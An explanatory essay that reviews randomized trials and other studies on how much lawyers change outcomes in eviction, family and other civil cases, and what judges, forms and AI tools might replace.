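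In this model, a lawyer who only negotiates better cannot reduce the number of judgments. If judgments fall, the lawyer must have changed what one side would get without a settlement (its outside option) or what it can offer in one. In Memphis, a lawyer could do this by making eviction slower for the landlord or by helping the tenant get rental assistance. Caspi and Rafkin count the assistance as part of the tenant's outside option, since a tenant could sometimes get the money even if the landlord refused to take part. But a better outside option alone makes people less willing to settle, so the money probably worked mainly by letting tenants offer landlords the rent they were owed.

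After the fund ended, the lawyers kept postponing hearings at about the same rate, but their effect on judgments mostly disappeared. Delay without the fund's money evidently did not persuade many landlords to give up.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the two sides find every deal that would benefit them both. Many tenants don't know that they can propose a payment plan, or are too frightened to call the landlord. A lawyer could prevent a judgment just by starting the conversation, without changing either side's outside option. The drop in judgments is therefore weaker evidence about the cause than the model implies, and the case for money has to rest on other evidence.

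Caspi and Rafkin also surveyed tenants to see whether lawyers won better terms in private deals, or merely replaced court evictions with informal ones in which the tenant leaves under pressure. They found only small differences, which chance could explain. But only 39 percent of tenants responded, and the response rate differed between the groups, so the survey can't answer the question. It does show that court records are incomplete, because about two-thirds of respondents had lost their homes, and more than a third of these had left without an eviction judgment.

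### Evidence that the money mattered

The lottery randomized who was offered a lawyer but not when the fund closed, so anything else that changed around then could have made lawyers less effective. For example, the judgment rate in the comparison group rose from 57 to about 73 percent, perhaps because the fund had been protecting some tenants without lawyers or because the later cases were harder to win.

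Caspi and Rafkin checked the second possibility by reweighting the data so that tenants in the two periods had similar recorded characteristics, and the gap between the periods grew. They also found no other important change in local eviction policy. Neither check can rule out unrecorded differences.

Payment records provide more direct evidence. While the fund was open, lawyers raised the share of tenants who received assistance by 23.8 percentage points. Judgments tended to fall most among the groups of tenants for whom lawyers increased assistance most.

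The researchers then estimated how much of the lawyers' effect remained after accounting for whether tenants got the money. They used only cases from before the fund closed, so other changes in 2023 could not affect the estimate. The offer of a lawyer had reduced judgments by 21 points before the fund closed and by 4 points afterward. A simple adjustment for assistance lowered the 21 points to 14, and more detailed adjustments, including for when the money arrived, lowered it to about 9. By these estimates, assistance accounts for 41 to 72 percent of the difference between the two periods. In the podcast, Rafkin put the share at about half.

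Tenants who got the money may have been on better terms with their landlords, whose cooperation the application often required, and this could distort the analysis. To address this, Caspi and Rafkin compared tenants who applied in busy weeks, when the fund was overloaded and less likely to pay, with those who applied in other weeks. They found that the money played at least as large a role as in the first analysis. This method would mislead only if busy weeks were also bad weeks to be in eviction court for some other reason, which is possible but not obvious.

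The researchers had planned to look for this difference. Their draft states that they registered the comparison on December 21, 2022, ten days before the fund closed and before they could have seen the later results. The trial's public registration, *The Effects of Legal Assistance on Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin 2023), discloses that they first registered the trial after assigning some tenants and collecting some court outcomes. Rafkin received funding through the nonprofit, and Rafkin's partner ran its rental-assistance work for part of the study. The main outcomes come from court records, which leave less room for bias than a survey would.

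Money alone was probably not enough, since other research, including work by Rafkin, found that emergency rental assistance by itself had little effect on evictions. In Memphis, The Works also offered about 200 tenants a counselor, who gave advice on the case but did not go to court or contact the landlord. Caspi said in the podcast that this was not enough either, though he hesitated to draw strong conclusions because the group was small and many of the tenants heard from the counselor too late to benefit.

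Most plausibly, the lawyers postponed the hearing, convinced the landlord that payment was coming and made sure the landlord dropped the case once it arrived. They mostly connected tenants with resources outside the courtroom, whereas Rafkin had imagined them "taking out their dusty tomes" and astonishing the judge.

Greiner, who hosts the podcast, suggested that someone without a law degree might reassure a landlord just as well as a lawyer, and Caspi agreed that limited help with asking for a postponement could be more efficient. The Memphis trial compared full representation with almost no help, so we can't tell from it how much of the lawyer's help was necessary.

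### What tenants thought a lawyer was worth

After the fund closed, Caspi and Rafkin asked 227 applicants to choose between a free lawyer and various amounts of cash. A few randomly selected tenants got what they chose, so the choices had real consequences. On average, tenants valued the lawyer at $691, more than twice what a case cost the program. Forty-two percent preferred the lawyer to $1,000, even though applicants' average income was about $1,400 a month.

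This is surprising because lawyers were preventing few judgments by then. When the researchers instead estimated the benefit from the earnings tenants would keep by avoiding eviction, they got just $75.

In the podcast, Caspi said that even tenants with accurate expectations valued a lawyer at more than $600, though some tenants may have expected too much. Tenants valued an iPad at $108 by the same method, so they weren't simply picking the non-cash option without thinking. When asked why they wanted a lawyer, 63 percent mentioned reducing stress, 56 percent mentioned help with negotiating, and only 39 percent mentioned fighting the eviction in court.

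One tenant who used a wheelchair told the researchers he had known he would lose his apartment, because the new owners were raising the rent. His case looks like a failure in the court data, but the delay gave him time to find an accessible place and avoid becoming homeless.

His example is a good reason not to evaluate legal aid by court judgments alone. The $691 figure still calls for some caution. A tenant could in principle have taken $1,000, hired a lawyer for a few hundred dollars and kept the rest, so some of the value may reflect how hard it is for tenants to find a lawyer they trust. The figure also leaves out what delay costs landlords, many of whom in Memphis are not rich.

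### Whether rental assistance explains the other trials

If lawyers in Memphis helped mostly by finding money, the same might be true elsewhere, and the Manhattan trial fits this idea. Legal Aid staff reported that the lawyers there pressed the welfare agency when it had paid too little of the overdue rent or sent it to the wrong landlord, and obtained special grants for clients who qualified. In the project's guidelines, the first example of a case that needed a lawyer was a tenant who could not afford the rent but was entitled to government help with it.

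Caspi and Rafkin combined their results with those of earlier studies and estimated that rental assistance explains a little over half of the variation in lawyers' effects. That figure is very rough because there are so few studies. Caspi and Rafkin had also already seen the results they were trying to explain, and several other differences between the studies would explain those results about as well.

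The Massachusetts trials are the hardest to explain with this theory. One found a large effect and the other found none, but they took place in the same state at around the same time, so tenants in both probably had access to similar assistance. Differences in the lawyers' tactics, the court's mediation and the help available to the comparison group explain these results better.

All four trials fit a broader version of the theory, in which lawyers help when they have something to use that tenants could not easily use themselves. In Manhattan, they had complicated housing rules and a welfare agency's mistakes. In the District Court they had procedure, and in Memphis they had the emergency fund. In the Housing Court, the lawyers did not use some of their procedural tools, and the court and the same-day lawyers gave other tenants part of the help a lawyer would have offered. This version is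 so flexible that it would be difficult to prove wrong, but it does predict that where the law gives tenants few defenses and the city provides no money for overdue rent, lawyers paid for by the city will delay many evictions and prevent relatively few.

The table sets out the four trials, with Memphis divided into its two periods.

| Trial | Households offered full representation / not offered | What the comparison group got | Offer effect | Use effect |
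|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Housing Court, 1993–94 | 134 / 134 | No help from the project | 20 points fewer judgments | About 38 points fewer |
| Massachusetts District Court, published 2013 | 129 in total | Mainly help with forms | About two-thirds kept their homes, compared with one-third | Not calculated here |
| Massachusetts Housing Court, published 2012 | 85 / 99 | A class or meeting, then access to a same-day lawyer | No detectable difference in who kept the home | Not calculated here |
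| Memphis, whole trial, from 2022 | 307 / 833 | An email about tenants' rights | 13.9 points fewer judgments | 22.5 points fewer |
| Memphis, rental assistance available | Part of the same trial | The same email | About 21 points fewer judgments | 37 points fewer |
| Memphis, after rental assistance ended | Part of the same trial | The same email | About 4 points fewer judgments | 8 points fewer, possibly chance |

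## Family courts, where the imbalance can run either way

Family courts handle divorce, child custody, support payments and protection from abuse. A parent usually faces another individual, who probably has no more experience of litigation, rather than a property company or a debt buyer. The parent without a lawyer isn't always the poorer one. Trinder, Hunter and colleagues reported in *Litigants in person in private family law cases* (2014) that before the 2013 legal-aid cuts in England and Wales, people living on benefits were more likely to qualify for a free lawyer, while people in work often earned too much and represented themselves.

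The judge's job is also different when parents disagree about where a child will live, because the judge has to weigh the child's interests as well as the parents' arguments, and can reject terms that both parents accept. Evidence may also come from someone who works for neither parent. In England, for example, judges can ask for a report from Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts about children's welfare.

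It is also hard to say who won. A father who asks to have his children for half of every week might get only alternate weekends and still see them more than he did before the case. Researchers have to choose a measure, such as sole custody or the number of visits, and a better result for one parent on that measure is not necessarily better for the child.

### Four patterns of representation

In a family case, both parents may have lawyers, or neither, or only the applicant (who started the case), or only the respondent. Researchers need to compare all four patterns to see how lawyers affect outcomes.

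Suppose mothers get the custody arrangement they asked for in 70 percent of cases where only the mother has a lawyer, and in 40 percent where only the father has one. Where both parents have lawyers, or neither does, mothers get it in 55 percent. In this example, having the only lawyer shifts the rate by 15 percentage points in that parent's favor, and the other parent can cancel the advantage by hiring a lawyer too. A researcher who compared only the cases with two lawyers and the cases with none would find no difference, and could wrongly conclude that lawyers don't matter.

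Comparing cases where both parents have lawyers with cases where neither does is better for studying how lawyers change the case itself, such as how long it takes or whether the parents settle. But selection is a particular problem in this comparison because one parent's hiring a lawyer can lead the other to hire one. A mother who gets a letter from the father's lawyer, for example, has good reason to hire her own. Both parents are also more likely to hire lawyers when they expect a fight, so cases with two lawyers are probably harder to begin with.

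### Custody, support and protection orders

Most American studies of custody and support use court files and measure the effect of one party's lawyer, often without separating all four patterns of representation. Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski reviewed eight family law studies and found that results favored people with lawyers in all eight.

A simple comparison of cases with and without lawyers can be misleading. The Women's Law Center of Maryland examined 1,867 divorce and custody cases filed in 1999 and found that courts were more likely to award alimony (support for a former spouse) when the plaintiff had a lawyer. They were also more likely to award it when the defendant had one, even though the defendant's lawyer was usually there to prevent or reduce the award. Defendants had probably hired lawyers because they were likely to have to pay. Once the researchers adjusted for other features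 of the cases, the relationship between defendants' lawyers and alimony awards turned slightly negative, and chance could explain it.

In the center's follow-up study of 2,533 cases from 2003, husbands with lawyers had an estimated 2.6 times the odds of receiving alimony as husbands without them. Few husbands receive alimony, so the difference in percentage points is small. If 2 percent of those without lawyers received it, for example, about 5 percent of those with lawyers would. For wives, the adjusted estimate was too uncertain to show a benefit from having a lawyer.

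Parents with lawyers were also more likely to get sole custody in the follow-up study, though the center warned that this finding only describes the cases. A study of 1,100 California families who filed for divorce in 1984 and 1985 found that parents with lawyers were more likely to have the children live with them. The researchers offered an alternative explanation, that parents willing to fight for custody are more likely both to hire a lawyer and to get custody.

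The California study also suggests that lawyers change what parents ask for. In interviews, parents tended to say they wanted sole custody, but those with lawyers were more likely to request joint custody. In a 1991 survey of people divorcing in Phoenix, Arizona, those with lawyers were more likely to say they had changed their minds about child support, visits and the division of property. A parent who asks for less on a lawyer's advice may be more likely to get it, so the share of requests that courts grant is a poor measure of what the lawyer achieved.

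The outcome is clearer for protection orders, which typically forbid an accused abuser from contacting or approaching the person who asked for the order. In Dane County, Wisconsin, 69 percent of petitioners with lawyers got a temporary order, compared with 55 percent of those without. In a survey of women seeking help with domestic violence, the figures were 83 and 32 percent.

Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski doubt that selection could produce such large gaps. But selection could fairly easily produce the 14-point gap in Wisconsin, because lawyers with limited time may take the women who have police reports or photographs of injuries. The 51-point gap is harder to explain by selection, though women who gave up before the hearing may have had neither a lawyer nor an order, and the survey had only 142 participants. Lawyers probably help people get protection orders, but these two studies suggest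 effects of very different sizes.

### A divorce trial in Philadelphia

The best evidence on lawyers in family cases comes from a randomized trial of the simplest kind of divorce. *Trapped in Marriage* (Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues, 2018) studied 311 low-income people in Philadelphia who wanted a divorce and whose spouses had not already sued for one. All had asked for help from Philadelphia VIP, a charity that finds volunteer lawyers and was usually the last free option for a divorce. Most were women, and more than half had been separated for over two years. They had been married for an average of 12 years.

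Between January 2011 and July 2013, the researchers randomly chose 74 of the 311 people for the charity to try to match with a lawyer. The other 237 got self-help materials, an offer to answer questions by phone and, if they qualified, a referral to a reduced-fee lawyer. The researchers then searched court records in Philadelphia and six other Pennsylvania counties.

| Result | Charity looked for a lawyer (74 people) | Self-help and phone advice (237 people) |
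|---|---|---|
| Divorce case on file in Philadelphia within 18 months | 54.1% | 13.9% |
| Divorced in Philadelphia within three years | 45.9% | 8.9% |
| Divorce case on file in any of the seven counties within 18 months | 60.8% | 36.3% |
| Divorced in any of the seven counties within three years | 50.0% | 25.3% |

Gaps this large are extremely unlikely to be due to chance. After adjusting for changes in the odds of selection during the trial, the researchers estimated that the offer's effect on divorces was about 40 percentage points in Philadelphia (interval 29 to 52) and 29 points across all seven counties (interval 18 to 41). The published version, *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (Greiner, Degnan and colleagues, 2021), reports the same result for Philadelphia.

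The effect of having a lawyer, as opposed to being offered one, is less certain. The estimates were 87 percentage points for divorces in Philadelphia and 64 across the seven counties, but the second could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 90. The researchers could see whether someone in the comparison group had a lawyer only if there was a court case, so they had to estimate the rest. The 87-point estimate also looks odd because 88 percent of the group offered a lawyer had one, but only 46 percent got divorced in Philadelphia. The estimate fits those results only if people who would have found a lawyer anyway rarely divorced there, which is possible because many people filed elsewhere.

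Only 12 of the 237 people in the comparison group got divorced within three years with neither a lawyer on record nor a spouse who filed the case for them, and only one of those 12 did so in Philadelphia.

In the 45 cases on file for people matched with these lawyers, the spouse had a lawyer in only three, and the records showed only one live hearing. Of the 37 divorces in the offered group, 30 ended the marriage and settled nothing else. The trial therefore mostly compared cases where only the applicant had a lawyer with cases where neither side did, and the main obstacle was the court's own procedure.

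Someone without a lawyer often started at the courthouse self-help center, which did not help with simple divorces and sent people to a law library several blocks away. The library sold a 166-page manual, also free online, for $16.20. Instructions for the first document took up ten pages. The filing fee was about $329. For at least part of the study, a lawyer could get it waived by certifying that the client was poor, but a person without a lawyer had to file a petition with photo identification and proof of income.

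The applicant then had 30 days to get the papers to a spouse in Pennsylvania. Even if both spouses wanted the divorce, they had to wait 90 days before signing consent forms and then file them within another 30 days. After a further notice and usually another 20-day wait, the applicant filed a "Praecipe to Transmit the Record" to notify the judge that the case was ready. If the applicant missed a step, the case could sit indefinitely without anyone sending a reminder.

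The manual also told people to get a blank divorce decree with a red seal from the court and fill it in on a typewriter. Anyone who made a typing mistake was supposed to go back for a new form. The court disputes this. It told the researchers that it accepted black-and-white forms and that its staff routinely corrected errors, but people who relied on the manual had no way of knowing that.

The typewriter can't explain most of the result. It came near the end of the process, and about 80 percent of people who filed a case eventually got divorced. Most people in the comparison group never filed. Degnan and colleagues did not have the resources to ask them why, but suspect that the process looked overwhelming from the start, especially to people already dealing with poverty and the shame of a failed marriage.

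Confusion may have contributed. The researchers separately enrolled 60 people who wanted a divorce and said their spouse had already sued them. Court files showed an earlier case for only 28 of them. Some of the others may have lied to improve their chances of getting a lawyer, but some probably did not know whether a case existed.

Lack of motivation is a less convincing explanation, because 51 people in the comparison group had cases in Cameron or Potter County, two rural counties that charged under $90 and could handle an agreed divorce by mail. These were the wrong counties for people from Philadelphia, so the court would dismiss the case and keep the fee if the spouse objected. Applicants also had to make a ten-hour round trip if the judge wanted to see them.

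Degnan and colleagues conclude that the court should simplify its procedures, and they see little support in their results for a civil right to counsel. By the end of enrollment, the charity could look for lawyers for only 15 percent of eligible people, and the researchers did not expect funding ever to cover the rest. Simpler procedures would surely help. Still, within 18 months, only 14 people in the comparison group had filed outside Philadelphia with neither a lawyer on record nor a spouse who sued. Others may not have heard of the cheaper counties, which were well known mainly to family lawyers.

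### England and Wales after the 2013 cuts

The legal aid cuts took effect in April 2013 and covered most private family cases, which are disputes between family members rather than cases where a public authority seeks to protect a child. Trinder explains in *Taking Responsibility?* that legal aid remained available mainly to victims of domestic violence. The Law Gazette reported figures for 2016, and the Ministry of Justice's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026) updates them to 2025.

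| Period | Both sides had a lawyer | Only one side did | Neither did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2013 | 47% | 42% | 11% | Trinder and colleagues |
| April–June 2016 | About 27% | About 39% | 34% | Law Gazette |
| 2025 | 15% | 38% | 47% | Ministry of Justice |

The share of cases with a lawyer on only one side hardly changed. Overall, the cuts seem to have turned cases with two lawyers into cases with none, rather than making the typical case more lopsided. The comparison is approximate because the 2013 figures cover only cases about children, and the family courts have since changed their system for recording cases. In January to March 2026, neither side had a lawyer in 49 percent of cases, according to New Law Journal's *Slight improvement in public family law resolution* (2026).

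Individual cases can be seriously imbalanced even when the average is stable. A parent who can prove abuse may get a free lawyer while the accused parent has none. In other cases, the victim can't get legal aid and the abuser can afford a lawyer.

Trinder and colleagues studied 151 cases in five courts just before the cuts, observing hearings, reading files and interviewing the people involved. In 75 of the cases, some parties had lawyers and others did not. According to the University of Exeter's summary of the project, *Litigants in person in private family law cases*, people represented themselves mainly because they couldn't afford a lawyer, and only about a quarter did so even partly by choice. Only a small minority could competently handle every part of their case, even counting people with a good education or professional experience.

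The researchers chose cases to cover a wide range of situations, not at random, so the study is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. It also can't show how many results a lawyer would have changed. Trinder and colleagues summarize an earlier government review, which found that people without lawyers tended to do worse, but few of the studies it covered had fully accounted for how complicated the cases were.

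Research since the cuts has mostly asked parents about their experiences. Mant (2020), in a doctoral thesis on people who represent themselves in these cases, argues that the cuts worsened longstanding problems with access to advice. *New research on litigants in person and the family court* (2018), an LIP Network account of doctoral research, reports preliminary findings that people had lost trust in the system and that some felt worse off than when they started. Parents with lawyers may often feel the same way after a custody dispute, so these accounts are weak evidence about the effect of losing a lawyer.

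### Whether lawyers prolong the conflict

Some people object that giving each parent a lawyer makes family disputes longer and more hostile. Lawyers who charge by the hour earn more from a long case, and a combative letter from a lawyer can make it harder for parents to cooperate later. New Law Journal's *Legal representation drops in family courts* (2016) gives average durations for private family cases in England and Wales from April to June 2016 that, at first glance, support the objection.

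| | Respondent had a lawyer | Respondent had no lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant had a lawyer | 16.0 weeks | 10.7 weeks |
| Applicant had no lawyer | 19.6 weeks | 13.5 weeks |

Cases with two lawyers took two and a half weeks longer than cases with none, but lawyers in general did not seem to prolong cases. Cases were about three weeks shorter when the applicant had a lawyer, whether or not the respondent had one, and five or six weeks longer when the respondent had one.

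The most likely reason is that respondents hire lawyers when they plan to contest the case. Respondents who agree, or never reply, have little need for a lawyer, and their cases end quickly. A lawyer could still cause some of the delay, particularly when representing a parent who already has the children and benefits from leaving things as they are. The averages aren't adjusted for case difficulty, so they can't separate these explanations.

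Having fewer lawyers has not obviously made the courts faster. The Ministry of Justice put the average private family case at 37 weeks in 2025, more than twice as long as cases with lawyers on both sides took in 2016, though rising caseloads and other changes could easily explain the difference.

There is also some evidence that lawyers help parents settle. In a study of 317 custody plans from King County, Washington, which Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski describe, parents chose mediation more often when at least one had a lawyer. When both did, their plans more often required shared decisions and included more visits. Parents who were already cooperative may have been more willing to pay for legal help. In England and Wales, though, fewer people used publicly funded mediation after the 2013 cuts, apparently because family lawyers had been the main source of referrals.

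Trinder and colleagues found something similar in disputes about money. English courts hold a hearing to help divorcing couples negotiate a settlement. The researchers observed ten of these hearings, and at least one spouse had a lawyer in each. They suggest that judges and lawyers generally expect such hearings to work less well without lawyers.

The Philadelphia lawyers didn't create much conflict either. The 45 case files contained only three contested motions, and the judge had to rule on none of them. But those lawyers were unpaid volunteers in cases with little to fight over, so they are a poor test of what happens when both parents pay lawyers by the hour in a custody dispute. A direct test would have to randomly offer lawyers to both parents in contested cases, which none of these studies did.

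## What lawyers contribute, and what judges, forms and chatbots can replace

An experiment that offers people a lawyer can show that the offer helped, but usually not which part of the lawyer's work made the difference. In Memphis, much of the benefit seems to have come from postponing hearings and getting rent money to landlords, and neither requires a law degree. If a judge, a better form or a chatbot could supply the useful part, courts could help many more people than they could provide with lawyers.

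### What a tenant gets from a lawyer

Suppose a tenant whose heating has been broken since November has stopped paying rent. A lawyer knows the law (the broken heating may be a defense) and the procedure (how to file an answer, when it is due and how to ask for more time). Sociologists call both kinds of knowledge substantive expertise.

After a few hundred cases in the same courthouse, the lawyer also knows which judge grants postponements, which clerk can find a missing file and what payment plan the landlord's attorney usually accepts. This knowledge is called relational expertise, and a lawyer who moved to another city would have to learn much of it again.

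A lawyer's mere presence may also help. *Does Lawyering Matter?* (Tippett, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) describes some scholars' argument that a lawyer's appearance signals to the judge and the other side that a case has merit. This is plausible if lawyers turn down weak cases. The effect should fade if every tenant gets a lawyer, because having one would no longer indicate anything about the case.

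A leaflet can explain the law, a good form can guide someone through a procedure, and a chatbot can attempt both. None of them can easily copy a lawyer's working relationships or reputation, so the case for cheaper help depends on how much those matter.

### Sandefur's synthesis of 17 studies

Sandefur (2015), in *Elements of Professional Expertise*, tried to work out what lawyers contribute from 17 earlier studies, which spanned more than four decades and covered about 18,000 decided civil cases. According to the University of Illinois' *Attorneys in civil courts make bigger impact working the system*, the studies differed too much in design, time and place to yield one number. Sandefur therefore compared broad ranges of possible effects.

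The technique, called nonparametric bounding, calculates the largest and smallest effects that fit the data, then narrows the range by adding assumptions. Suppose half the tenants in a court have lawyers, and 60 percent of them win, compared with 30 percent of the others. Nobody knows how the others would have done with a lawyer. If all of them would still have lost, the overall win rate with lawyers for everyone would be 30 percent. If all of them would have won, it would be 80 percent. By the same reasoning, the win rate with no lawyers at all could be anywhere from 15 to 65 percent. The effect of lawyers is therefore between a loss of 35 percentage points and a gain of 65, a range too wide to be useful.

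If a lawyer never turns a win into a loss, the effect can't be below zero. If the tenants who got lawyers also had cases at least as strong as everyone else's, the effect can't exceed the 30-point gap in the raw data, so the range is 0 to 30 points. This range is more transparent than a single adjusted figure because readers can see which assumption produces each limit. But the assumptions can be wrong. In the Hawaii public housing study, lawyers tended to take the tougher cases, which would violate the second assumption.

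Sandefur concluded that lawyers' impact is "potentially very large," and "spectacular" compared with what people achieve on their own. Sida Liu, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports that lawyers' command of basic procedure mattered more than their command of legal doctrine. Their substantive expertise had the largest impact in the least complex fields, the opposite of what one would expect if deep legal knowledge mattered most. In an interview with the university, Sandefur described the useful skill as knowing "how to move paper around" and which office to visit when.

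Lawyers also seemed to make courts follow their own rules, especially in traditional trial courts. Sandefur said that courts with heavy caseloads, including many eviction and immigration courts, often become "lawless" about their own procedures and rules of evidence. When a lawyer appears for the side that usually has none, people in the courtroom start to consider whether they should apply the law.

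A judge may be more careful when a lawyer is present because the lawyer might object or appeal, or because the judge trusts that particular lawyer and, by extension, the client. Sandefur emphasizes trust, arguing that poor or disabled litigants are often suspected from the start of being delinquents or malingerers, and that a familiar lawyer can dispel this suspicion. If judges are careful because they worry about objections, court observers or an easier appeal might produce the same care without a lawyer, but they would not make a judge trust the litigant.

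The synthesis can't separate these explanations. A more basic weakness is that it infers what lawyers contribute by comparing different kinds of cases, and the clients differ too. Liu points out that people in the simpler fields are usually disadvantaged one-shotters, while clients in complex fields are often repeat players who already know the procedure. Lawyers could therefore add less in complex cases because their clients need less help, even if legal knowledge is essential there. Liu seems right that it would be misleading to conclude such knowledge is unimportant.

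The studies also covered only decided cases, so they are a poor guide to what lawyers do in settlement talks. Most of the studies did not assign lawyers at random, so the bounds can describe the uncertainty from selection but can't remove it.

### A different answer from federal employment cases

Tippett and colleagues used the text of lawyers' briefs (written arguments) in 444 federal employment cases to predict who would win summary judgment. Citations to earlier decisions were the best predictor. Briefs that cited the same cases as many other briefs tended to win, and those that relied on unusual cases tended to lose. Sentence length did not predict who won. Briefs that used words like "clearly," which writing teachers tell lawyers to avoid, were slightly more likely to win.

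This may not contradict Sandefur, even though finding the right precedent is a matter of knowing the law. Legal research could easily matter a lot in a federal discrimination suit, which often depends on how earlier courts treated similar facts, but little in an eviction, which may depend on whether the tenant filed an answer.

The study also predicts results without explaining them. A lawyer with a strong case has more favorable precedents to cite, so good citations may partly reflect a strong case. This matters for chatbots because they can add citations to any complaint, whether or not the case is strong.

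### The other side's lawyer

A representative's value also depends on the opposing side. Shanahan, Carpenter and Mark (2016), in *Lawyers, Power, and Strategic Expertise*, examined 1,700 unemployment insurance appeals in Washington, D.C., over two years. Employers had representatives twice as often as claimants did. Both sides did better with a representative, but claimants gained more, and results also depended on whether the other party had one.

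An employer who has been through ten of these hearings may need little help with the next, which would explain why employers gain less from having a lawyer. This suggests that legal-aid offices should consider the opponent as well as the client, since the same claimant may manage alone against an absent employer but need a lawyer against a represented one.

Representatives also used more of the available procedures. But represented claimants did worse when their representatives used certain evidentiary procedures than when they did not. Shanahan and colleagues treat knowing when to use a procedure as a separate skill, which they call strategic expertise. For example, a lawyer who knows how to cross-examine a witness may be wise not to if the employer has failed to prove something and the witness might supply the missing evidence.

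Representatives may also simply fight harder over evidence when a case is going badly. The researchers compared simple proportions, so they can't rule this out. But if strategy is part of the explanation, a guide listing every procedure available to a claimant could do some harm. The Arizona self-help website may have done so by leading some tenants to fight cases they would have been better off settling.

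### When the judge does some of the lawyer's work

A judge already knows the law, the procedure and the people who work in the courthouse, but it is still unclear whether a judge who actively uses that knowledge can make up for a missing lawyer.

The oldest randomized evidence comes from an experiment in two cities' juvenile courts, which Vaughan Stapleton and Lee Teitelbaum published in 1972 as *In Defense of Youth*. Offering juveniles a lawyer reduced findings of delinquency in one city but had no discernible effect in the other, where hearings were more informal and the judge dominated them.

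That could be good or bad for children without lawyers. As with the Massachusetts Housing Court, the informal court may have done some of a lawyer's work for everyone, or it may have kept lawyers from being useful. Comparing how often courts in the two cities found children delinquent would not show which explanation is right, because the police in each city may have brought different kinds of cases.

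A small effect of lawyers is therefore weak evidence that a court treats people without them fairly. The Boston unemployment hearings, where judges took an active role, are more encouraging because most claimants who were not offered a lawyer won, though many of them had found help elsewhere.

Most judges in busy civil courts do not seem to follow reformers' advice to explain more, ask more questions and simplify the process. *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (2022), by Carpenter, Shanahan and two co-authors, studied judges in three American jurisdictions and found that they generally explained little, kept strict control over the evidence people could present, and left the legal complexity in place. Yet questions can make a difference. In the Chicago eviction courts, tenants were far more likely to offer a defense when the judge asked for one.

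The usual objection is that a judge who helps one side is no longer neutral. A landlord's lawyer who has prepared a case properly has reason to resent a judge who builds the tenant's defense. A judge who has spent ten minutes developing a theory of the case may also find it hard to reject it.

This objection is stronger against some kinds of help than others. A judge should not tell a tenant which settlement to accept or which facts to keep quiet about. But a judge can ask every landlord for the notice and the rent records, and ask every tenant whether they have paid anything since and whether the home has serious defects. These questions will help tenants more often than landlords, because landlords' lawyers raise their points unprompted. The questions are still fair, because the landlord has to prove the claim anyway.

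Sandefur (2019) argues that people have access to justice when the relevant legal rules, including both sides' right to tell their story, govern how a problem is resolved, whether or not lawyers take part. By that standard, asking about a defense the law provides is part of the judge's job.

There are practical limits to how much an active judge can help people without lawyers. A judge with a minute or two per case can't ask many questions, and can't call an inspector or apply for rental assistance for a tenant. An active judge also doesn't help people who settle in the hallway before the hearing or never come to court.

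Courts can protect absent defendants by checking plaintiffs' documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. Four percent had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment, 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32 percent had errors that needed correcting before judgment.

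Their AI assistant for reviewers finds the relevant passages and cites them. It helped most with requirements that took a lot of searching through documents, reducing errors on them by up to 62 percent and time by up to 34 percent. Neutrality is little concern here, because the reviewer applies the same checklist to every plaintiff. But a checklist can only catch problems that appear in the plaintiff's own papers, so it can't reveal, for example, that the defendant already paid the debt in cash.

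### Forms and helpers without law degrees

Sandefur thinks no country can afford a lawyer for everyone, and suggests finding out which parts of the job don't require law school. Some studies in the synthesis included nonlawyer advocates, such as paralegals, social workers and union representatives. Lawyers did better on average, but they outperformed these specialized advocates by much less than they outperformed people on their own. The comparison is rough because lawyers and advocates may have handled different cases. Still, it fits the idea that familiarity with one type of hearing helps more than a general legal education.

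Forms are cheaper still. A well-designed answer form can list the common defenses with a box beside each, so a tenant who has never heard of the warranty of habitability can still raise it. This gives the tenant some of a lawyer's knowledge of the law when it is needed, but it doesn't help at the next stage, when the landlord's lawyer proposes a deal. In the Massachusetts District Court trial, tenants who got mainly help with forms kept their homes far less often than those who got full representation, so in at least some courts forms are not a full substitute for a lawyer.

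A chatbot is more flexible than a form because it can answer questions about a particular case at every stage. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Tippett and colleagues proposed a free tool that would recommend citations to litigants who couldn't afford legal databases.

### More people suing without a lawyer

Excluding cases brought by prisoners, the share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party stayed near 11 percent for about twenty years. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that it rose to 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. The annual number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 before 2023 to 41,490. The increase was largest in fields where much of the work is giving a clear account of the facts, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and there was almost no increase in patent and securities cases.

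Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, to 39,167, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly, to 3,896. Tenants and debtors are mostly defendants, and their cases are in state courts. The federal figures therefore show that more people are starting cases alone, but they are not evidence that people who get sued are defending themselves better.

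Whether AI caused the rise is less certain. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticizes Shah and Levy's use of AI-detection software, which can flag the writing of non-native English speakers as AI-generated and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. It also objects that they ignored older causes of self-representation, such as the economy.

The point about the economy is not very persuasive, because the share barely moved during the Great Recession. Shah and Levy also call their study descriptive. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, provide a better test by comparing these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. Prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the non-prisoner cases, or 5.7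 points after adjusting for earlier trends. All three researchers work for an AI company, but the court records are public. AI is the obvious candidate to explain the difference, though something else could have changed for everyone except prisoners.

The criticism of detectors is more serious. Shah and Levy's detector found AI text in 18 percent of a sample of federal complaints from early 2026, up from 1 percent in 2023. It wrongly flagged only one of 800 earlier complaints, so false alarms were probably rare. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same state-court complaints, depending on its settings.

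The Stanford researchers calibrated detectors on filings in which judges had found citations to nonexistent cases, since these almost certainly involved AI. They then estimated how many new filings were more similar to these than to filings from before ChatGPT. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), more than a third of the civil suits filed in 2026 in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI.

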